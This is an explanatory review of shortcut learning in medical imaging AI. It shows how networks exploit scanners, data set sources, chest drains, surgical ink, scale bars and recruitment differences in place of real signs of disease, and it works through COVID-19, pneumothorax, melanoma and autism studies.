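The first row resembles the Mount Sinai model and the second the Adelaide model, yet both detectors give the cue the same weight, $d_2$. A weak detector's performance depends more on the cue because the detector has little other information, so its AUC falls sharply after matching. A stable AUC after matching shows that a model can perform about as well without the cue, but the model may still use it.

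*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) provides experimental evidence from photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of light into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. The team used calf images of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries, taken on two machines of the same model. Even after the team corrected the images for known machine artefacts, a network identified which machine had made each image, with an AUC of 1.0. On patches of tissue 3 millimetres square, the AUC was 0.98.

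The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease. Each training set had 96 people, half of them diseased and half from each machine. The sets differed only in how the diseased people were divided between the machines. In *Supplementary*, the study's online annex, Bender, Knopp and colleagues give the AUCs for test sets with different splits. The percentages in the table are the disease's prevalence on machine 1 and machine 2.

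| Training data | Test data: 25% / 75% | Test data: 50% / 50% | Test data: 75% / 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 37.5% / 62.5% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 25% / 75% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the network is identifying the machine instead of the disease. It does no better than chance when the disease is equally common on both machines, and much worse than chance when the association reverses. More realistic gaps in prevalence also had an effect, but the test set had only 64 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The two machines were also different versions of the same machine model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

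The network in the first row did about equally well on both machines. Its early and middle layers still contained information about the machine, but balanced training data had stopped the network from using it.

The study attributes the strength of the shortcut partly to the difficulty of the diagnosis, because the machine was very easy to recognise while detection of the disease scored only about 0.77. This fits the calculation above and Compton and colleagues' finding that adding data from a second hospital harmed detection of pneumonia more than detection of an enlarged heart. But the photoacoustic study covered only one disease, and none of these studies varied the difficulty of the diagnosis while keeping the cue the same.

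### Is context legitimate evidence?

Context can help a model diagnose a hip fracture. An 85-year-old who has just fallen is more likely to have a broken hip than a 40-year-old with a sore one, and doctors read images better when they know the clinical context. Badgeley and colleagues accept this argument for a system that works without a doctor. Such a system can benefit from patient and care-process variables, and in their view it doesn't matter whether anyone knows that it does.

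The objection concerns a system that gives its score to a doctor, who will combine it with what she already knows about the patient's age, symptoms and history. If the score already reflects some of those facts, she counts them twice.

Likelihood ratios make the error easy to see. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency in people with the disease divided by its frequency in people without it. To update the odds of disease, one multiplies them by the ratio for each independent finding. Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture, so the odds are 3 to 97, or 0.031. Suppose also that 60% of patients with a fracture and 15% of those without have a priority order, and the rest have a routine one. A priority order then has a ratio of 60/15, or 4, and a routine order has a ratio of 40/85, or 0.47. Finally, suppose that the appearance of the bone has a ratio of 5.

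For a patient with a priority order, the correct odds of a fracture are 0.031 × 4 × 5 = 0.62, a probability of 38%. If the model has detected the urgency in the image, its score has a likelihood ratio of 20, which already includes the factor of 4 for the order. A doctor who thinks the score reflects only the bone will multiply by 4 again and get odds of 2.5, a probability of 71%.

| Order | Ratio from the bone | Correct probability | With the order counted twice |
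|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5 | 38% | 71% |
| Routine | 5 | 7% | 3% |
| Priority | 1 (no information) | 11% | 33% |

The second row shows the more dangerous error. The bone looks suspicious, but counting the routine order twice brings the probability back to that of an average patient, so the doctor may miss a fracture. The third row is closest to the Mount Sinai model, which seems to have had little information from the bone. Its score would mostly repeat the doctor's suspicion but look like independent confirmation of it.

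Badgeley and colleagues simulated this situation. They represented the doctor with naive Bayes, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. They compared it with a model that learned from the image and the records together and could therefore allow for the overlap.

| Records used | Records alone | Image score added as if independent | Image and records modelled together |
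|---|---|---|---|
| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and care-process variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Double counting lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. The simulated doctor still did better with the image score than without it, so this experiment does not show that a score that includes context is worse than no score. AUC may understate the harm, because it would not change if every patient's probability were too extreme but their ranking stayed the same. The simulation also involved no real doctors, who might give less weight to a score they distrusted.

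A further problem is that many care-process variables record a clinician's judgement. A doctor marks an order as urgent because she suspects something serious, and the hour at which she orders a blood test can also show how worried she is. A model that detects the urgency adds nothing to what she knew, and its score will become less reliable if the hospital changes how it assigns patients to machines.

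Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the model the context as separate inputs alongside the image, so that doctors can see how much each contributed to the score. For instance, a doctor who could see how much being past menopause had raised a woman's estimated risk could adjust the estimate if she was on hormone replacement therapy.

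## COVID-19 detectors trained on data sets joined from different sources

In many early COVID-19 data sets, an image's source completely determined its label, whereas the scanner used at Mount Sinai only partly predicted whether a hip was broken. The disease was new and X-rays of it were scarce, so researchers often took positive images from one public collection and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as in the machines, the file format, the style of the left and right markers or the age of the patients, then predicted the label.

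When a data set is joined by label, one source supplies all the positive images ($a = 1$) and none of the negative ones ($b = 0$), so a program that recognises only the hospital has an AUC of $(1+a-b)/2 = 1.0$. In the pooled pneumonia test, both images in about a quarter of the pairs came from the same hospital, and a model had to examine the lungs to order those pairs correctly. A data set joined by label has no such pairs, so it cannot teach a network to rely on the lungs rather than the marker in the corner.

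In an article from the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), researcher Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding". He adds that techniques for weakening milder associations do not work here. Some, for instance, train a network to produce features that contain no information about an image's source. When source and label coincide, those features contain no information about the disease either.

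### An audit of copied detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way as the published detectors and examined what the networks had learned. They reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, research teams tended to publish instructions for making a detector instead of the trained detector itself. The group therefore designed a representative network and trained hundreds of variants, so the results concern close copies rather than the original detectors.

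The group assembled two data sets. The last column gives the share of AP (front-to-back) views.

| | Source of negative images | Source of positive images | AP views (negative / positive source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set I | NIH collection, 112,120 images | GitHub-COVID, 408 images | 40% / 26% |
| Data set II | PadChest, 96,270 images | BIMCV-COVID-19+, 1,596 images | 5% / 58% |

Data set I imitates the ones that earlier teams had used. Its positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Data set II was supposed to be fairer, because both halves came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had released them. But its positive and negative images still came from separate collections, which covered different periods. The negative images, from PadChest, came from one hospital, and the COVID-19 images came from several.

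DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC above 0.99 when they tested networks on unseen images from the data set used for training, but only 0.76 or 0.70 on images from the other data set. They say the model lost half its performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. An AUC of 0.99 is 0.49 above that level, and 0.76 is 0.26 above it.

The group checked two other possible causes of this fall. Large networks might be unusually prone to learning shortcuts, but two simpler models had the same gap. The COVID-19 label might also have meant different things in the two sets of images. Images chosen for scientific papers probably show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the group relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only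 those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

### Markers, corners and shoulders

To find out which cues the networks used, the group first made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. Their method blends an X-ray with COVID-negative ones in steps and records how sensitive the output is to each pixel at each step. Some maps marked the lungs, but others marked features that radiologists do not routinely check for signs of COVID-19: the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the bottom corners of the image, the left and right markers, and arrows that only the GitHub-COVID images carried.

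The group then trained two generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. An image passed through both had to end up nearly unchanged, which discouraged needless alterations. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, which is a real sign of the disease or its absence, but they also had markers added or removed and borders of a different brightness.

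These alterations show how the two collections differ, and so which cues the detectors could have used. The detectors reliably gave the opposite diagnosis for the altered images, so the alterations must have included much of what the detectors used. But because the lungs and the markers had changed together, this test could not separate their effects.

DeGrave and colleagues isolated the effect of the markers by swapping them by hand between a positive and a negative X-ray. They reported the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of disease. Converted to probabilities, the detector's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell from above 99.99% to about 99%, which is a large change in the odds but left the diagnosis the same.

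As a control, the group swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's score more. Shoulder position also affected the score. The shoulders tended to appear at the very top of positive images, and when the group moved a negative image's shoulders up to the top corners, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, although the probability stayed below 1%.

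These numbers describe individual images, so they show that a detector used the marker and the position of the shoulders, but not how much its overall score depended on either. The fall in AUC between data sets is a better guide to how much the score depended on such cues in total, though it does not identify them.

### When the external test has the same flaw

DeGrave and colleagues warn that some of the external AUC of 0.76 may also come from shortcuts, because a cue can carry over to the new data. Networks they trained to recognise the patient's sex or the X-ray view worked well on both data sets. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both data sets, a detector can score better on each by recognising men. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both data sets.

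They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. That inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from shortcuts.

An external test can mislead badly when the X-ray view differs between its positive and negative sources. In data set II, 58% of the images from the positive source and 5% of those from the negative source were AP views. A program that checks only the view would therefore have an AUC of about (1 + 0.58 − 0.05)/2 = 0.77, slightly better than either real network achieved on its external test. A detector could learn to rely on the view from other data in which AP views went with COVID-19, which is plausible because staff often use this view for patients who are too ill to stand. Its developers could then take an AUC of 0.77 in Valencia as proof that it worked at new hospitals.

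This cue probably did not help the networks in the study. In data set I, AP views were less common in the source of the positive images, so a network that had learned this association would have applied it incorrectly in data set II, where it was reversed.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found a larger reversal in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*. They first tried to remove the obvious cues by using images as close to the raw files as they could get, keeping only frontal views and cropping each image to a box around the lungs. Their networks had to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia.

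| COVID-19 images | Pneumonia images | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH collection | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region | PadChest (Valencia) | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The first network did worse than chance on new sources, presumably because it had learned features of the German images that happened to be more common among the pneumonia images in the new collections. With different collections, the same features could have produced a high score.

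Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspect that some shortcuts carried over. They tested both networks on COVID-19 images from Arkansas, which neither had seen. The network trained on Spanish COVID-19 images was 88% accurate, and the one trained on German images was 68% accurate. This is weak evidence because every Arkansas patient had COVID-19, so accuracy is just the share of images that a network flags. A network that flagged every image would score 100%.

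The team then tried to repair the first network by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Valencia and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, the California collection. Its accuracy on those two sources improved. However, the COVID-19 and pneumonia images again came from different sources, so the network may have learned only to tell Valencia from California. Heat maps did not show whether it had, and the team acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that the network used medically relevant features.

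### Children in the comparison group

Joined data sets were common in this literature. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, preprint 2020, journal version 2021) reviews models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. The preprint covers work up to October 3, 2020. Of 319 relevant papers, 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed assessment. The reviewers judged that none of the 61 had produced a model of potential clinical use.

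Sixteen of the 61 used a comparison group from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. Many of these children had pneumonia, although researchers sometimes describe them as healthy controls. The main problem was age, because the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults and a network could separate the groups by the size of the rib cage. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a network identified the source collection with an AUC of at least 0.92 from images with the lungs removed.

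Many papers did not mention that the comparison patients were children. Part of the reason may be what the reviewers call "Frankenstein" data sets, which people assemble from existing collections and release under a new name. The makers of one such data set combined several collections without noticing that one of them already contained another. The same X-ray can then appear in both the training and the test data. One of the 61 papers claimed to test externally on a collection that included both collections used for training. Only 12 papers had a truly external test.

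### Coughs and speech

Recruitment can cause a similar problem even when a single study collects all the data. Researchers also tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing and speech. One group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported up to 98.5% accuracy, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study shows lack of reliability*.

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested audio-based screening on 67,842 volunteers in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. The volunteers recorded themselves coughing, exhaling sharply and reading out "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". Recordings of the sentence gave the best results. When the team randomly divided the volunteers into training and test groups, the AUC was 0.846.

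The volunteers came from two programmes. The national testing service, Test and Trace, mostly tested people because they had symptoms. REACT, a survey that invited a random sample of the population, contributed a higher proportion of people without the virus. Symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated with COVID-19 among the volunteers (0.66) than they would be in a general population in which 2% are infected (0.15). A network that could detect from a recording whether someone had symptoms would do very well on these volunteers.

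The team built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, alike in age group, gender, recruitment programme and main symptoms. On this set, the AUC fell to 0.619. Training on matched data raised it only to 0.635, so the low score was not simply due to the network learning symptoms because they were easier to learn than a strong signal of infection. Even the 0.62 may partly reflect unrecorded confounders, such as background noise, although the team's checks for this were inconclusive.

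A network that detects a cough is using a real sign of COVID-19, unlike one that detects a metal marker. But people already know whether they have a cough and can report it on a questionnaire, so the useful comparison is between the recordings and a questionnaire. Coppock and colleagues made this comparison on a test set that resembled the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms.

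| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recording alone | 0.733 |
| Reported symptoms and personal details | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

A program given only whether a person had any symptoms would score (1 + 0.65 − 0.20)/2 = 0.725 by the formula for a single yes-or-no cue. This is almost the same as the score in the first row, from the network that analysed the recording. Symptoms alone could therefore account for nearly all of the network's score, without any sound specific to COVID-19, although this does not prove that the network detected only symptoms.

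Adding the recording to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03, a difference too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The "no evidence" in the paper's title therefore fits the recording alone better than the combination. It is less clear whether the gain would matter in practice. When the team weighed infections prevented against needless isolation, whether the questionnaire was better with or without the recording depended on the assumptions.

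### What changed afterwards

The X-ray detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School in 2021 that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one detector, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that, as a remedy, every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative images. Some later data sets did this, with very different results. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on two data sets of similar size. One was COVIDx, a public data set from the makers of COVID-Net. The other came from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, which had collected positive and negative images at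 the same hospitals over the same months. The team tested both models on three other collections, which were one from Wisconsin, one from Valencia with both positive and negative images, and MIDRC, a large public collection from many institutions.

| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

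A developer who compared only internal scores would choose the wrong model. The Henry Ford score of 0.78 is also a more believable estimate of how well a chest X-ray can detect COVID-19, because some infected people have normal-looking lungs.

The team found two of the cues that made COVIDx easy to classify. They took X-rays without any disease, altered the sharpness or contrast of half of them and trained networks to tell the altered images from the rest. Although these networks had not been trained on any COVID-19 images, they separated the positive from the negative images in COVIDx with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. Other shortcuts may remain in those collections, but the Henry Ford model's steady external scores suggest that it did not depend much on local shortcuts.

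Better data sets therefore exist, although COVIDx was still available for download in December 2022. The effect of reporting standards is harder to establish. Checklists for medical AI papers already existed in 2020, but most of the deep learning papers that Roberts and colleagues screened failed the items that the team considered essential. A complete report makes a joined data set easier to spot but does not improve the model. Independent testing has still not become routine, judging by the 2026 review by Phuntsho and colleagues.

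## Collapsed lungs and skin cancer: drains, ink and rulers

Collecting diseased and healthy images at the same hospitals fixes the problem of a data set that joins diseased images from one place with healthy images from another, but it does not help with cues such as drains, ink and rulers, because clinicians add these to patients who are ill or suspected of being ill.

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or wholly collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and then take follow-up X-rays. Those X-rays show the tube, and their reports may still mention the pneumothorax, so data sets built from reports can include them as positive cases.

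### Finding the drain instead of the disease

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public copy of CheXNet that Zech had trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80%. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

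These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the team compared both groups with the same healthy images, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The three scores may therefore come from slightly different sets of images, but that would not explain the 0.17 gap between the two groups.

The gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. But a working drain removes the air, so the later X-rays should be harder to read. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by Oakden-Rayner that found positive labels on images taken after treatment.

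Healthy images with a drain are more informative, because they contain no pneumothorax to detect (unless the label is wrong). *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a network gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, whether or not the images were labelled with the disease. The evidence on healthy images presumably comes from CheXpert, since the study had no drain labels for healthy NIH images.

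In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in false alarms. They had an AI coding agent build a pneumothorax model from the NIH collection, and 40% of its false alarms were on images with drains. They estimated that the share would be 16% if drains did not affect the model.

A clinician then asked the agent to make the model depend less on drains. The new model caught 68% of the pneumothoraces without a drain and 55% of those with one. So cases with a drain are probably not inherently easier to detect, although the correction may have taught the model to treat a drain as a sign of health.

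### What happens when the drain and the disease disagree

The clearest evidence comes from training sets that researchers built to contain the shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, selected CheXpert images so that 75% of those with pneumothorax and 25% of those without had a drain. They then calculated one AUC for diseased images with drains and healthy images without them, and another for the reverse.

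| Network | Drain and disease agree | Drain and disease disagree |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, trained throughout | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP, only the final layers trained | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, only the final layers trained | 0.898 | 0.642 |

An AUC of 0.226 means that in 77% of pairs, the DenseNet scored a person with a drain and no pneumothorax higher than a patient with an untreated pneumothorax. The drain affected the other two models, both foundation models, less but still considerably.

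The DenseNet had not malfunctioned. In the training data, diseased images were three times as likely as healthy ones to show a drain, and healthy images were three times as likely as diseased ones not to show one. If a model weighs this evidence correctly, adding a drain to an image should therefore multiply its estimated odds of disease by nine.

The bell-curve calculation for hip fractures works here too. If disease raises the average signal from the lungs by $d$ standard deviations, the best possible model has an AUC of

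$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2 \pm \ln 9}{\sqrt{2}\,d}\right),$$

with a plus sign when drain and disease agree and a minus sign when they disagree. The DenseNet reached about 0.73 on both tests after Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without drains. If 0.73 is what the lungs alone can provide, $d$ is 0.87, and the formula gives 0.99 and 0.12. The network's scores of 0.995 and 0.226 are similar, so it did roughly what the training loss rewards.

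The numbers are imprecise. The test set had only 100 images, and another network labelled the drains. Kina and Petersen kept only the images that network was most confident about, so the drains may have been unusually easy to see.

### Newer models and a misleadingly small gap

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that learn by matching medical images with text, without training them further on pneumothorax labels. They measured how well each model detected pneumothorax when every diseased patient had a drain, and again when none did.

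Five of the six models did better with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a prevalence-adjusted measure of how well a model picks out the diseased images. According to the paper's abstract, all six did worse without drains, but the results section makes an exception for CXR-CLIP. That model had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another collection, so it had little performance to lose.

The gap almost disappears in the most recent replication. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) took one of the same six models, left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its features. On the NIH test set, the AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

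The newer model may still rely on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also split the healthy images by whether a drain was present, and seem to have compared diseased and healthy images within each group. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help to rank them, so even a model that relied heavily on drains could have similar scores in both groups. The 2019 study apparently compared pneumothorax images with and without drains against the same healthy images, so drains could raise the score.

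The drain labels are also doubtful. People labelled the diseased images, but a network labelled the healthy ones, and it reported drains in 10,494 of 22,931 (46%). Zhao and colleagues used a different drain detector on the same collection and got a figure of 16%, which suggests a much lower share. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images themselves and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. They advise caution about their own results for this reason.

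### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case. A model can fail on one kind with little effect on its average score, so the failure can go unnoticed if nobody has labelled the kinds separately.

A model can do worse on some cases for reasons other than a shortcut. The Adelaide hip fracture model, for example, caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. A network trained to tell normal from abnormal limb X-rays had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with worn joints. The signs of wear are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal.

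The paper describes three ways to find such groups:

- Experts list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test images accordingly. This takes a lot of work, and it misses any kind that the experts didn't think of.
- An expert looks through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. This is quicker, but a rare kind of case may never catch the expert's eye.
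- A program groups images with similar features and compares the error rates. When the team grouped the pneumothorax images in this way, 17% of those in the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The program can't explain what the groups have in common, so a person still has to look at the images.

Evaluators usually split test data by attributes the hospital recorded, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot reveal groups that nobody recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes results on subsets as an important requirement for US Food and Drug Administration approval, but developers can report results only for subsets that the data identify.

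### Surgical ink on the same moles

A doctor may outline a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen before removing it. If she photographs the mole after marking it, the ink shows that she found it suspicious.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how ink affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 skin lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. They then photographed the same lesions with ink on the skin, and cropped the inked pictures to remove the markings. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

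| Images | Melanomas caught | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 (16%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 (54%) | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 (3%) | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The AUC fell much less, because every lesion in the second set had ink, and raising all the scores together does little to change their ranking. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, the AUC could fall more, since an inked mole could score higher than a melanoma without ink.

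Winkler and colleagues compared each lesion with itself, so their study supports a causal claim that the drain study could not. Patients with and without a drain differ in many ways, any of which could affect a network's score. The second photograph of a lesion may have differed slightly in lighting or angle, but that is unlikely to explain 41 more false alarms. The closest equivalent for drains would be to erase the tube from an X-ray and run the network again.

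The experiment does not show why the network responded to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been more common on the melanomas in its training data, but they did not count the markings. The network may also have mistaken the ink for the bluish areas that can be a sign of melanoma.

Cropping is weaker evidence about ink, because it also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the uncropped images without ink, so something other than ink must also have been raising the scores.

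### Rulers and scale bars

According to a popular story, a network trained to recognise skin cancer had learned to detect rulers instead, because doctors had put rulers next to the cancers they photographed. The story appears to go back to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page article in the Journal of Investigative Dermatology. Retellings seldom mention how many images had rulers or how much a ruler changed the network's score. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the network detected only rulers or just gave slightly higher scores to images that contained them.

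There is better evidence on scale bars, the printed rulers that some dermatoscopes add to a picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added different designs of bar to pictures of the same 130 lesions. The network they tested was again one already on the market.

Four of the designs significantly reduced specificity, the share of benign moles the network correctly cleared, to between 0% and 43.9%. Two designs also significantly reduced the AUC, in one case to 0.520, which is close to guessing. None of the designs significantly changed the share of melanomas the network caught.

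This experiment is cleaner than the ink study because a digital bar changes only the part of the picture it covers. It confirms that a measuring scale can change a diagnosis. But like the ink study, it does not show that the network learned the association from its training data, because an unfamiliar object might have a similar effect.

### Why these cues can survive an external test

A chest drain means much the same at every hospital, unlike the hospital signature in the pneumonia study. Suppose a program detects only drains, which appear in 80% of images with pneumothorax and 16% of those without. Its AUC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.16)/2 = 0.82, and it will have the same AUC at any other hospital where those percentages are the same, even if the machines, patients and image processing differ.

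Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that reliance on drains does carry over to other image collections. They tested their NIH-trained models on outside collections and measured the AUC on images without drains. The model trained to depend less on drains scored 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, where the original model scored 0.873, and 0.898 on images from Nagoya in Japan, where the original scored 0.701. It also depended less on drains in these collections. Some of the gain may come from two general techniques the agent had also added, which can improve a model regardless of drains.

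An external test can expose this kind of shortcut if it includes patients at a different stage of care, such as people who have just arrived in the emergency department. Another set of mostly treated patients will not expose it, even if they come from a distant hospital.

Shortcuts based on ink and scale bars may transfer less reliably between clinics. Doctors in many places mark and measure suspicious lesions, but some take the photograph before marking, and scale bars vary with the equipment. Only some scale bar designs seriously impaired performance, so a network could do well at one clinic and badly at another that uses a different dermatoscope.

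Surgical markings can also remain a cue in a data set that contains only cancers. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* tested whether a network can recognise melanomas that have grown deeper into the skin, and its data included images with these markings. The paper mentions a theoretical risk that doctors outline thick melanomas more often than thin ones.

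### The patient without a drain or a mark

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. The patients who most need a diagnosis therefore have no drain to help the network. If a hospital used the network to decide which emergency X-rays a radiologist should read first, almost none of the patients with a new pneumothorax would have a drain yet, so the relevant AUC would be close to 0.77. A buyer might have seen only the 0.87.

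For skin cancer, by contrast, the ink experiment directly shows harm to people whose benign moles a doctor has already marked. They may face needless worry or surgery. The evidence that the network misses unmarked melanomas is much weaker, since it comes from a single lesion that the network missed without ink and caught with it.

Networks may still miss unmarked melanomas. If ink raised the scores of many of the melanomas used to set a network's threshold, that threshold may be too high for melanomas without ink. The patients at risk would be those whose family doctor photographs a mole before a specialist has seen it.

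## Autism from eye photographs and beer drinking from knee X-rays

A radiologist can see a broken hip or a collapsed lung in an image, and so can check a network's answer even if the network relied on a scanner or a drain instead. Doctors can't make that check when a network predicts something they can't see in the image. Two studies made such predictions, and in both, the result itself was the first reason for suspicion. One reported perfect detection of autism from photographs of the eye. The other used knee X-rays to predict whether people drank beer, a deliberately absurd target.

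### A perfect score

In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (2023), Kim, Hong and colleagues used 1,890 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photographs came from 958 children and adolescents at Severance Hospital in Seoul, half of them autistic and half typically developing. The team trained networks in groups of five, combined their predictions and tested them on the 15% of participants it had held back, about 144 people.

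The AUC was 1.00, and the networks classified all or almost all of both groups correctly. Single networks did about as well as groups of five, and performance did not drop for four-year-olds, the youngest participants. The networks' average entropy, a measure of uncertainty from 0 to 1, was 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the chosen answer.

Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, and they miss some people. *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024), published on the website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, argues that a network that truly recognised autism should have found at least one undiagnosed person among the 479 controls. The argument is reasonable but weak for a test of this size. Kim and colleagues cite an American estimate that 1 in 36 children is autistic. If doctors had missed a quarter of those children, the 72 or so controls in a test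 set would include an average of 0.5 undiagnosed children, so there could easily have been none to find.

The size of the difference that the score implies is a better reason for doubt. Suppose the networks reduce each retina to one number, which follows a bell curve in each group. If the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best threshold classifies a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of people correctly. Networks with a true accuracy as low as 98% could classify all of the roughly 144 people in the test correctly, but even 98% requires the averages to be 4.1 standard deviations apart. The average heights of men and women differ by about two standard deviations, enough to classify only 84% of people correctly by height. An anatomical difference twice as large would be remarkable in autism, which no eye doctor can diagnose by looking at the retina.

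### Two rooms and fifteen years of photographs

The hospital's psychiatry department recruited the autistic participants between April and October 2022. The controls' photographs came from the ophthalmology department's archive and dated from December 2007 to February 2023.

The two groups were also photographed in different rooms. According to the study, as quoted by Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, staff photographed autistic participants in a space "distinct from a general ophthalmology examination room", where they photographed the controls. They used a separate space so that the setting would feel warm and familiar, and caregivers came along to keep the children comfortable. But this meant that the diagnosis determined the room, just as it determined the source of the image in the COVID-19 data sets joined by label.

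A retinal photograph shows only the inside of the eye, not the room. The room could still affect the image through the camera, the flash strength, the operator's habits or the lighting, which changes the size of the pupil. The critique's author admits not knowing how the networks might have recognised the room, and the remark that the equipment was "probably" different is a guess. Even two cameras of the same model might have differed enough to be told apart, as the two photoacoustic machines did.

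Even if the rooms had been identical, a network could have told the groups apart by when the photographs were taken, because a hospital is likely to replace cameras and update software over 15 years. Suppose the controls' photographs were spread evenly over the 183 months of the archive. Only 7 of those months, or 3.8%, overlap with the recruitment of the autistic participants. By the formula for a single yes-or-no cue, a program that checked only whether a photograph came from those seven months would have an AUC of (1 + 1 − 0.038)/2 = 0.98. The controls were probably not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows that a network could separate the groups well with very little information about the retina.

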